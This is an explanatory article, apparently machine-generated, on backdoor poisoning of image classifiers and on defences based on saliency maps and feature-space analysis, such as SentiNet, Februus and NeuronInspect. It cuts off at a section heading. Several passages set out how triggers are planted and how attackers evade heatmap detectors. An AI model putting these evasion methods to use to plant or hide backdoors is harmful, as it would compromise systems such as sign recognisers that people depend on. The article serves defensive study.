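# Detecting backdoors in neural networks with saliency maps and feature-space analysis, and the invisible triggers made to defeat them

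## What a backdoor is and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or transformation chosen by an attacker. The model otherwise works as its owner expects. A backdoored image classifier, for example, gives any image with the trigger the label the attacker wants. Attackers mostly plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding altered samples to the training data. The first such attacks on deep networks date from 2017, and researchers still test them mainly on image classifiers.

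To look for a backdoor, a defender can draw a saliency map, a heatmap of how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output, and check it for a suspicious hot spot. A defender can also use feature-space analysis, which means searching for training samples whose internal values, the numbers the network computes as it processes them, are far from those of the rest of their class. Attackers have responded with triggers too faint for a person to notice, and with poisoned samples whose internal values also resemble those of clean samples.

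Much of this work goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added a small yellow square to pictures of American stop signs, changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and trained a network on a mixture of these and unaltered pictures. The network classified ordinary signs about as well as one trained only on unaltered pictures, but it classified most stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), counts BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

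### How altered samples become a backdoor

A classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it. An image goes in as a list of pixel values, a list of scores comes out, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. In between lie layers of simple arithmetic. If a₀ stands for the image, layer i computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ are the adjustable numbers, φ is a fixed non-linear function, and aᵢ is the layer's list of activations, one per neuron.

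Training sets a model's weights and biases. The trainer supplies labelled images, a loss function measures how far the model's scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases over many passes to reduce the total loss. To evaluate the model, someone runs it on a validation set of labelled images not used in training and counts the correct answers. No step checks whether the training labels are correct.

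Early layers of an image network respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. The activations of a late layer, often the last one before the scores, form the image's representation. The small digit-recognition network in BadNets has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, so each picture of a digit becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the feature space. Images that the network treats alike tend to lie close together in this space, even when their pixels have little in common.

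To make a poisoned sample, the attacker first stamps the trigger onto a clean image. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a method for finding backdoors in finished models, use a general formula for this which in slightly simplified notation reads

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x is the clean image, x' is the stamped image, Δ is the pattern (an image the same size as x), and M is the mask, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the original at each pixel. Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 and the pattern has brightness 240 at the same spot. If M = 1, the result is 240, and if M = 0, the pixel stays at 120. The BadNets mask is 1 under the sticker and 0 everywhere else, so the sticker completely covers the part of the image beneath it. A value between 0 and 1 mixes the two, so M = 0.2 gives 0.8·120 + 0.2·240 = 144. A low value over the whole image produces a faint overlay instead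 of a sticker.

The attacker then gives the stamped image the label of the target class, here "speed limit". Its true class, "stop", is the source class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) splits the training loss into a sum over clean samples and a sum over poisoned ones, which makes it fairly easy to see why the attack works. A poisoned stop sign has the same shape, colour and lettering as the many clean stop signs that carry the correct label, so the network cannot fit both groups using those features. The sticker separates them, so training lowers the total loss by associating the sticker with "speed limit" and leaving the rest of what the network has learned about stop signs unchanged.

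Gu and colleagues tested a network that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They used three stickers, each about the size a Post-it note would be on the sign. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
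| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can work when photographed on a real sign, but one photograph is little evidence of how often it does.

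Ordinary testing misses the attack because a validation set contains no stickers, and on sticker-free images the backdoored models' overall accuracy is close to the clean model's. All three backdoored models did get worse at recognizing speed-limit signs, the target class, with the bomb model dropping 12 points. But a customer who outsourced the training has no clean model to compare against.

Later experiments needed far less poison and reduced clean accuracy less. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) reran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 0.3% of the whole training set poisoned, or about 150 images out of 50,000, every triggered test image went to the target class, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for the unpoisoned model. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, poisoning 0.3%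 sent only 86.7% of triggered images to the target class, and it took 5% to send all of them there.

### What the attacker controls

In BadNets the attacker is the trainer. A customer sends the trainer a description of the network and some data, and accepts the weights that come back if they reach an agreed accuracy on a validation set. The attacker can poison the data, change the training settings or even write the weights by hand. However, *Backdoor Learning (2020)*, a survey of the field, notes that the attacker cannot alter the network's structure, because the customer would notice. The attacker therefore cannot add a separate sticker detector to the model and has to hide one in the weights.

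A weaker attacker supplies only data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) adapts the stop-sign example to this case. A malicious data curator or crowdworker can alter some fraction of the samples and their labels but cannot touch the training process or the final model. Unlike a malicious trainer, this attacker has to worry that someone honest may look at the data. A stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign is easy to spot, and Guo and colleagues consider wrong labels workable here mainly when the poisoned share is very small. Clean-label attacks keep every label correct so that an inspector finds no mislabeled samples.

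Both kinds of attacker differ from the maker of an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that fools a model that nobody has tampered with. The journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes the two attacks by the state of the model, which the backdoor attacker has corrupted in advance. The backdoor attacker therefore doesn't have to search for a pattern that works, but can choose any convenient sticker and use the same one on many stop signs.

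### What the defender holds

A defender who collects the training data and trains the model in-house can use a detector to classify each training sample as poisoned or clean, then delete the flagged samples and retrain on the rest. This is probably the best position for a defender, since the evidence of the attack is still there to examine. This defense assumes the attacker only supplied data. If the attacker trained the model, the customer may never see the poisoned set.

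A company that has bought or downloaded a finished model must instead find out whether the model is backdoored and, if so, towards which label. Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the model, some computing power and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but no example of the trigger and possibly no training data. Retraining from scratch may therefore be impossible, so the defender must either reject the model or repair it. This position is common. In the practitioner survey reported in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security (2023)*, 48.1% of participants said they take third-party models and fine-tune them, meaning they continue training them on their own data.

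Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept its early layers and retrained the last ones on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network built the same way from a model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% on the same two tests.

Once a model is in service, its operator can check each input for a trigger. During an attack the input contains the trigger, which the buyer of a model doesn't have, but the defender has less time to find it. A detector in a self-driving car, for example, has to finish before the car reaches the junction. If it finds a trigger, the operator can refuse the input or try to clean it.

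A defender's options also depend on access to the model's internals. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates white-box defenders, who have the model's internals or its training data, from black-box defenders, who can only send queries. A defender who sees only final labels cannot use feature-space analysis.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A clean dataset doesn't protect against a trainer who tampers with the weights, and finding that a model is backdoored doesn't identify which samples caused it. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, began by working on detecting backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report (2026)* concludes that robust security requires defences at every stage of the supply chain.

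### Measuring an attack and a detector

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class.

Suppose a test set has 100 images in each of ten classes, and the model labels 940 of the 1,000 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 94%. If the trigger is then stamped onto the 900 images outside the target class and the model gives 855 of them the target label, the attack success rate (ASR) is 855/900, or 95%. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class because the model should give them the target label anyway. Including them would give even a model with no backdoor an ASR of roughly 10%.

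A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. Suppose the target class has 1,000 training images, 50 of them poisoned, and the detector flags 45 of the poisoned images and 15 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate is 45/50, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 15/950, or about 1.6%. The poisoning rate in this example is 5% of the target class but only 0.5% of the whole training set if there are ten classes of equal size, so readers need to know which total a quoted poisoning rate refers to.

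Those rates may be good enough for cleaning a dataset, where the defender loses 15 clean images and leaves five poisoned ones behind. The defender can only find out whether five are enough to preserve the backdoor by retraining the model and testing it. For a deployed model, the same false positive rate could be far too high. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, the operator gets about 160 false alarms for each correct one.

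### Where the traces are

Every detector has to assume something about the attack. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without such assumptions, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. In the stop-sign example, if every picture with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", then in the training data the square is just another feature of speed-limit signs. The defender therefore has to assume that the attack leaves a footprint, which Tajalli and colleagues define as a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour. They measure footprints in the input, in feature space and in the model's parameters. Saliency maps rely on a footprint in the input, and feature-space analysis relies on one in feature space.

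Feature-space defenses assume that a backdoored network processes clean and triggered images differently even when it gives them the same label. When the network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stickered stop sign as speed limits, Chen and colleagues argue, it relies on the features of a speed-limit sign in the first case and on those of a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. This difference should appear in the late layers, and in the early attacks it did. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network (the last of the layers that scan the image for shapes) that activated only when the trigger was present. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer of several backdoored models by how strongly they reacted to the trigger. In a model for German traffic signs, the average activation of the top 1%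 rose from about 43 on clean images to 304 on triggered ones. The backdoor still worked when the researchers switched off the other 99%.

A sticker trigger changes only a few pixels, but it changes them a lot. Tajalli and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The BadNets patch changed the pixel values by a total of 13.2, compared with 230 for a faint overlay covering the entire image. The largest change to any single value was 0.81 for the patch and 0.19 for the overlay. Because the patch's changes are so concentrated, a defender who can work out which pixels drove the model's answer has a fair chance of finding it.

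## Finding a visible patch trigger with a saliency map

To find a sticker on an image, a defender needs to know which part of the image produced the label. SentiNet and Februus, two defences against patch triggers, both locate that part with Grad-CAM, which draws saliency maps for image networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM to explain ordinary predictions, two or three years before the defences appeared.

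### How Grad-CAM draws its map

A convolutional layer scans its input with a set of small filters. Each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because that layer's filters respond to fairly complex things, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still record where in the image each response came from. Later layers lose that location information.

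The defender first picks a class, usually the one the model has just predicted, and takes its score y before the network turns the scores into probabilities. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient of y with respect to every entry in every feature map. The gradient is how much y would change if that entry rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the Z positions of feature map k gives the map's weight:

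αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tiny network with two filters has labelled a stickered stop sign "speed limit". The first filter responds to the sticker, in the bottom-right corner, and the second to the lettering of the stop sign. Their feature maps are

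A¹ = [[0, 0], [0, 4]] and A² = [[3, 1], [1, 0]]

If the gradients of the speed-limit score over the first map are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average is 0.5, so α₁ = 0.5. Let the average over the second map be −0.2, since stop-sign lettering counts against "speed limit". The weighted sums are then

- top left: 0.5·0 − 0.2·3 = −0.6
- top right: 0.5·0 − 0.2·1 = −0.2
- bottom left: 0.5·0 − 0.2·1 = −0.2
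- bottom right: 0.5·4 − 0.2·0 = 2

ReLU turns the three negative values into zeros, so the map is 2 in the bottom-right cell and 0 elsewhere. To make a mask, the defender keeps every cell above 0.3, which is 15% of the maximum, so only the bottom-right cell remains. If the image is 32 by 32 pixels, that cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels with the sticker somewhere inside it.

Averaging the gradients may look arbitrary, but for one type of network it gives exactly the right answer. Suppose the network computes its score by averaging each final feature map and adding up the averages with weights wₖ:

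y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The gradient is then wₖ/Z at every position in map k, so the average is also wₖ/Z. This is the network's own weight divided by a constant, which disappears when the heatmap is rescaled. Many networks have further layers between the last feature maps and the scores, which make the gradient vary with position and the average only an approximation. A hot spot in such a network is good but inexact evidence of what raised the score.

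Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and removing the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.7% to 75.0%. Negative regions tend to belong to other objects in the picture. Even 59.7% is high, though it includes photographs that the network had misclassified. The 15% threshold comes from the same task.

The maps are also coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels across. A sticker smaller than that shows up as a blob larger than itself. But Grad-CAM takes little computation, only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Covering one patch of the image after another to see what changes takes many passes.

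### From a hot spot to a verdict

A defender can't tell from a heatmap alone whether an image contains a trigger, because clean images have hot spots too. In a photograph of a dog, the hot spot may be the dog's head. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) distinguishes the two cases by pasting the suspect region onto other images. An attacker wants a trigger that works on almost any image, so a trigger cut from one image should also change the labels of others, but a dog's head pasted onto a picture of a car usually won't make the network label it a dog.

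SentiNet first looks for other classes that might be in the picture. It uses selective search, a standard segmentation algorithm, to divide the image into many candidate regions based on edges and textures. The model classifies each region, and SentiNet keeps the classes predicted with the highest confidence, excluding the one the model gave the whole image. Chou and colleagues kept two, slightly more than the average number of classes in an ImageNet picture.

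SentiNet then draws a Grad-CAM mask for the predicted class and one for each of the other classes, and subtracts the others from the first. In one example, a face-recognition model's heatmap covered both the trigger and the person's face. The face also supported the other classes, so subtracting their masks left the trigger. SentiNet also keeps the unsubtracted mask as a candidate, in case the subtraction removes too much.

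Next, SentiNet cuts out the suspect region, pastes it onto about 100 clean test images, and counts how many of them the model now gives the suspect label. A high count is suspicious, but a large region can also change labels by covering up what was in the test image. SentiNet therefore fills the same shape with random noise, pastes that onto the test images, and records the model's average confidence. If confidence stays high, the shape wasn't hiding much, so the region's content must have changed the labels.

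Suppose pasting a cut-out sticker onto 100 test images makes the network classify 95 of them as speed limit signs, while a noise patch of the same shape leaves average confidence at 0.9. This is almost certainly an attack. If a large region cut from a clean photograph changes 50 of the 100 labels, but a noise patch of the same shape lowers average confidence to 0.3, the region more likely changed the labels by covering the objects.

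Finally, SentiNet sets a threshold for detecting attacks. The defender has no triggered images to learn from, so SentiNet measures the same two numbers on clean images only. It fits a curve through the clean images with the highest counts at each confidence level, then flags an input as an attack if it falls outside the curve by more than a margin estimated from clean images.

### How well SentiNet worked

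Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on networks and attacks from earlier work. They counted only the attacked images that had actually fooled the model.

| Model and attack | Images that fooled the model | Caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser with a trojan trigger | 368 | 365 (99.2%) | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector with a flower backdoor | 134 | 114 (85%) | 13.1% |
| ImageNet classifier, digital patch | 338 | 333 (98.5%) | 4.8% |
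| ImageNet classifier, printed patch on video | 541 | 93.7% | 9.8% |

An attacker had altered the face recogniser's weights after training so that a small square in the corner made it identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. SentiNet mistakenly flagged one of 400 clean faces when it used random noise, and two when it used a checkerboard instead.

Only the road-sign detector had a backdoor planted by poisoning. It came from Gu and colleagues, and the trigger was a yellow flower on a stop sign. SentiNet did worst on this detector, missing 20 of the 134 successful attacks and flagging 19 of 145 clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to coarse heatmaps. The detector's grid was 12 by 12, compared with 16 by 16 in the face recogniser, so its masks were more likely to include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the grid size to check,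 and the two networks differ in many other ways.

Both ImageNet tests used an adversarial patch designed to make a model without a backdoor label images as a toaster. The tests are still useful because such a patch, like a backdoor trigger, changes the label of almost any picture. With two patches on each image, SentiNet's masks covered both 97.4% of the time.

To test the printed patch, the researchers filmed a banana alone and then next to the patch, in various positions and orientations. The undefended model classified all 610 clean frames correctly and all 541 frames with the patch incorrectly. SentiNet erred fairly often on single frames, but a majority vote over every ten frames was correct throughout the video. A car that sees the same sign for a second or two could also use a vote over several frames, if it could run the detector fast enough.

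SentiNet is slow. Chou and colleagues give a total of about 2.5 seconds per image: 2 seconds for segmentation, 0.4 for Grad-CAM and up to 0.1 for classifying the test images. They expected the last figure from a more efficient implementation. Their own code took about 2.5 seconds for that step, which would bring the total to nearly 5. In their survey, Guo and colleagues put the total at only three times the ordinary classification time, which is hard to reconcile with either number. Chou and colleagues consider 2.5 seconds acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for autonomous driving. A neural network could segment the image in about 0.02 seconds, but they rejected this option because an attacker can manipulate the network's output.

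### Attackers who know about SentiNet

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works, so Chou and colleagues also designed attacks on SentiNet's components. The obvious target is the heatmap. Because Grad-CAM's output is a differentiable function of the image, an attacker can adjust the pixels step by step until the heatmap looks as they want.

An attacker who could change every pixel could produce a hot spot anywhere, but when the attacker could change only the pixels inside a small patch, the hot spot stayed close to the patch.

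They then tried to remove the hot spot by optimising patches to both fool the classifier and keep the heatmap off the patch. They varied the balance between these goals, made 40 patches for each balance, and pasted each patch onto 100 images. Patches that were better at hiding were worse at fooling the model. At the best balance, about 10% of attempts fooled the model while the heatmap overlapped less than half of the patch, which counted as hiding.

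This trade-off is to be expected, because the patch changes the label by producing strong responses in the late layers, and Grad-CAM builds its map from those same responses. If the model's weights are fixed, lowering a patch's saliency therefore tends to lower its influence too.

The result assumes that the attacker can alter only a small region of the image. SentiNet also has trouble with patches that are small enough to leave other objects visible but too large for the noise test. When a larger patch is replaced with noise, the noise hides more of each test image and the model's confidence falls, as it does for large clean regions. A large, partly transparent patch passed as clean and still fooled the model about 90% of the time. Triggers spread over the whole image depart even further from the assumption of a small altered region.

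The tests also leave out an attacker who trains the model, since all of the heatmap attacks used patches against an untampered network. For backdoored models, Chou and colleagues discuss a simpler trick, in which the attacker trains the model to treat the noise pattern itself as a sign of the target class. The defender can respond by choosing the pattern after training. But the attacker might instead train the model to keep the heatmap's hot spot away from the trigger, and tests with fixed weights don't measure how well that would work.

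### Removing the trigger instead of rejecting the image

SentiNet rejects suspicious inputs, but a self-driving car approaching a junction still has to identify the sign. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) proposes removing the trigger and classifying what remains.

Februus treats every input the same way, without first checking whether it contains a trigger. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and replaces the most salient region with a grey box. A second network then repaints the box to match its surroundings, and the original model classifies the repaired image. In the stop-sign example, Februus removes the flower, the second network fills the gap with a plausible patch of red sign, and the model again classifies the image as a stop sign.

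Repainting is necessary because leaving the grey box in place can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%. Februus repaints with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator fills in missing regions and discriminators are trained to distinguish its output from real images. One discriminator examines the whole picture and the other examines the repaired region. Doan and colleagues trained the network on clean images with randomly placed holes, so they needed no labels or example triggers. They chose the size of the region to remove once for each task, making it as large as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean images below 2%.

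The tests of Februus used small photographs, two sets of traffic signs and a set of faces. The triggers were things that could plausibly appear in a scene, including a flower, a Post-it note and a flag on a T-shirt. All figures are percentages.

| Task | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy on clean images, before | Accuracy on clean images, after | Accuracy on repaired triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
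| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 0.25 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 0.00 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 96.6 |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100 | 0.12 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| Faces | 100 | 0.00 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.8 |

On traffic signs, clean images lost about 1.5 points of accuracy, while repaired triggered images lost almost nothing. This is probably because the most salient part of a triggered sign is the sticker, which the model doesn't need to classify the sign, whereas on a clean sign it is the sign itself.

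The method is also fast, adding between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Doan and colleagues cite about 100 milliseconds as acceptable for self-driving systems. They put SentiNet's time on the slowest of these tasks at 23.3 seconds, many times what SentiNet's developers reported.

Februus did less well against two other kinds of trigger. As the Post-it on the German signs grew to a quarter of the image, ASR stayed below 2%, but accuracy on the repaired images fell to 80.6% because too little of the sign was left to reconstruct. With a trigger that worked only on certain people's faces, Februus reduced ASR from 98.0% to 15.2%, and accuracy on the repaired faces was 83.6%. Perhaps the model relied on the face as well as the trigger, so the heatmap was less concentrated on the trigger.

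Doan and colleagues tested Februus's heatmap against an attacker who trains the model, which SentiNet's heatmap tests did not include. They added a penalty to the training loss for any Grad-CAM response on triggered images. A weak penalty had little effect on Februus. A strong one reduced both the ASR and ordinary accuracy, and brought the model's average confidence below 20%, which a defender would notice. They concluded that an attacker could evade the heatmap, but with these drawbacks.

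The attacks in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) showed that this conclusion was too optimistic. They got past both defences with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. A classifier using SentiNet's measurements was right at most 66.4% of the time against these attacks, compared with at least 97% against ordinary backdoors and 50% for guessing.

Februus can also be hard to set up. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) reimplemented it and found that its performance depended greatly on the layer used for the heatmap and the threshold for the mask. Raising the threshold removed less of each image, which usually protected clean accuracy but let more triggers through. The reimplementation used a simpler repainting method than the original, so its absolute numbers aren't a fair measure of Februus. But better repainting wouldn't remove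 the trade-off, because the defender has to choose the threshold without having seen the trigger.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes TRIM, a more recent defence that doesn't use a heatmap. It is meant for a defender who can send images to a model but can't see its gradients. An off-the-shelf segmentation model divides the image into regions. TRIM repaints one region at a time, runs the classifier, and marks the region as suspicious if the label changes. It then repaints all the marked regions together in the original image and classifies the result.

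Repainting a region tests directly whether it affects the label, which a heatmap can only estimate. But removing the main object from a clean photograph also changes the label, so TRIM ignores regions above a certain size. It can also miss a weak trigger that appears alongside a strong one, because repainting the weak one doesn't change the label while the strong one remains. In the best cases, ASR fell to 1.16% and clean accuracy was 87.87%. TRIM queries the classifier once for each candidate region, so it stores descriptions of the regions it has already tested and reuses the results for similar ones.

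Abbasi and colleagues recommend using patch-locating defences of this kind as one layer among several, first searching quickly for the trigger and then inspecting any suspicious-looking model more closely. That seems right, given how SentiNet and Februus fared against a malicious trainer.

### Checking a model before any trigger appears

All these defences need an image with the trigger in it, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) instead looks for traces of the backdoor in heatmaps of clean images.

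NeuronInspect draws a heatmap for every class the model can predict, whatever is in the picture. Given a clean photograph of a stop sign, it finds which pixels would raise the score for "speed limit", which would raise the score for "yield", and so on. In a backdoored model, the score for the target class should be unusually sensitive to the place where the trigger would go, even when no trigger is there. To make the heatmaps, NeuronInspect takes gradients with respect to the pixels, not the feature maps, and keeps only positive contributions.

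Huang and colleagues expected the target class's heatmap to be small, smooth and much the same from one image to the next. They measure each property with a number that should be low for the target class:

- The size of a heatmap M is the sum of its absolute values, Σ|Mᵢⱼ|.
- To measure smoothness, they apply a Laplacian filter, which responds where a value differs from its neighbours, and add up the absolute responses. A compact blob gives a lower total than scattered dots.
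- To measure persistence, they reduce the heatmaps from several clean images to highlighted and unhighlighted pixels and combine them with exclusive-or. For two images, this counts the pixels highlighted in one but not the other. If each map highlights five pixels and they share four, the count is 2. If they share none, it is 10.

A weighted sum of the three gives one score per class, and NeuronInspect then looks for an abnormally low score. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median score divided by the median of those distances. Suppose five classes score 40, 50, 52, 55 and 60. The median is 52, the distances are 12, 2, 0, 3 and 8, and the median distance is 3. The first class has an index of 12/3 = 4, above the cut-off of 2, so NeuronInspect reports it as the target of a backdoor. The last class has an index of about 2.7, but NeuronInspect does not report it because its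 score is above the median.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a clean model's highest index was 1.77. Backdoored models had indices from 3.64 to 6.67, with the lowest for a single-pixel trigger. NeuronInspect identified the right target class each time.

The test on German traffic signs was more demanding. Huang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models, using two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes. They compared NeuronInspect with Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class. NeuronInspect identified the right class in all 20 models, with indices from 3.04 to 4.03. Neural Cleanse identified the right class and no other in 11, and detected nothing in the four models with the largest trigger, which was 14 pixels square on small images of signs. A large trigger is difficult to reconstruct because it covers features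 that the model uses to classify clean images, but NeuronInspect doesn't reconstruct triggers. NeuronInspect was also about ten times faster, taking 54 seconds to check the 43 classes of traffic sign, compared with 557 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

Persistence seems to contribute the most to detection. In one of the traffic-sign models, all three measures together gave an index of 4.03, but neither size nor smoothness alone reached the cut-off. Persistence alone did, at 2.9, but it also flagged two classes that the attack had not targeted. The choice of triggers therefore matters, because the attacks placed them in fixed positions in the corners of the image. A sticker that works anywhere on a sign would be a harder test, because the sensitive pixels might then move from one image to the next.

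The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues report the index of only one clean model per dataset, and the MNIST model's index of 1.77 was not far below the cut-off. They also weighted the three measures differently for the two datasets, and a buyer with an unfamiliar model would have to choose weights without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

NeuronInspect detected one trigger that wasn't a patch, a translucent image laid over the whole picture. NeuronInspect's index for it was 2.24, just above the cut-off and lower than for any of the patches. Neural Cleanse missed it, with an index of 1.44.

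## Checking whether the saliency map can be trusted

SentiNet and Februus both depend on the heatmap covering the trigger. If the heatmap highlights something else, SentiNet cuts out the wrong region and Februus repaints it. This can happen even when the trigger is obvious to a person. In *What Do You See?* (2020), Lin, Lee and Celik show a photograph of a harvester that a backdoored network labels "tench", a kind of fish, because of a yellow square in the bottom-right corner. The heatmap for that label highlights the hay instead of the square.

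### Testing heatmaps on known triggers

Heatmaps of ordinary images are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the network used. A tester who plants a backdoor knows where the trigger is and that it caused the label. Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 ImageNet networks, all versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet. Half the networks had one target class and a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide as the trigger. The other half had eight target classes, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. Triggers appeared either in the bottom-right corner or at a random position.

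They tested seven explanation methods on 100 images. Four use gradients: Grad-CAM, backpropagation, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. Backpropagation takes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Guided backpropagation does the same but discards negative signals on the way back, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. The other three hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Occlusion slides a window across the image, feature ablation hides one predefined block at a time, and LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions remain visible.

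Lin and colleagues drew a rectangle around the most salient part of each heatmap and took three measurements:

- Overlap is the area shared by the rectangle and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1.
- The restoration rate is the share of images that get their correct label back after the tester replaces everything inside the rectangle with pixels from the clean original.
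- The leftover is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair.

Here are some of the results for networks with one target class.

| Network, trigger position and width | Grad-CAM: overlap | Grad-CAM: restored | Occlusion: overlap | Occlusion: restored | LIME: overlap | LIME: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, corner, 20 | 0.26 | 63% | 0.44 | 65% | 0.56 | 98% |
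| VGG-16, corner, 40 | 0.17 | 13% | 0.39 | 34% | 0.49 | 75% |
| VGG-16, corner, 60 | 0.22 | 24% | 0.54 | 45% | 0.43 | 60% |
| VGG-16, random, 60 | 0.23 | 22% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.42 | 68% |
| ResNet-50, corner, 20 | 0.16 | 100% | 0.50 | 93% | 0.57 | 97% |
| ResNet-50, corner, 40 | 0.59 | 100% | 0.24 | 34% | 0.39 | 68% |

With these corner triggers, Grad-CAM did well on ResNet-50 but badly on VGG-16. Lin and colleagues found that its rectangle usually covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but only a small area inside the trigger on VGG-16 and AlexNet. Occlusion did worse when the trigger's position varied, probably because its window moves in fixed steps and a trigger can fall across several window positions.

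Lin and colleagues credited only LIME with finding whole triggers, and its rectangle often matched the trigger exactly. LIME had the best restoration rate on 14 of the 18 networks with eight target classes and on eight of the 18 networks with one target class. But its average overlap did not exceed 0.70 on any network, so it must also have produced many poor matches.

### Why overlap and restoration disagree

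On ResNet-50 with the smallest corner trigger, Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16 but restored every image. A rectangle that is too large can produce this result. The trigger covers 20 × 20 = 400 pixels. If a rectangle of 50 × 50 = 2,500 pixels contains all of it, the overlap is 400/2,500 = 0.16, and repairing the rectangle still removes the whole trigger.

Repair can also fail when the overlap is high. A rectangle that covers 14 of the trigger's 20 rows and nothing else has an overlap of 0.7, but the remaining six rows may be enough to activate the backdoor. Lin and colleagues show an AlexNet example in which the heatmap highlighted almost the whole trigger, but the network still misclassified the repaired image.

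The restoration rate is also a generous measure because the tester repairs the image with pixels from the clean original, so a rectangle around the entire picture would restore it perfectly. A real defender has no clean original and must repaint the region, as Februus does, so every unnecessary pixel in the rectangle may erase some of the sign or face underneath. A heatmap used to guide this repainting needs a high overlap as well as a high restoration rate.

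The leftover doesn't penalise large rectangles either. It rose with trigger size, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the methods cannot fully recover large triggers. But some of the rise comes from trigger size alone, since missing half of a 60-pixel-wide square leaves nine times as many pixels as missing half of a 20-pixel-wide one. The falling restoration rates for LIME on VGG-16 are better evidence for their claim.

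### How the scoring changes the ranking

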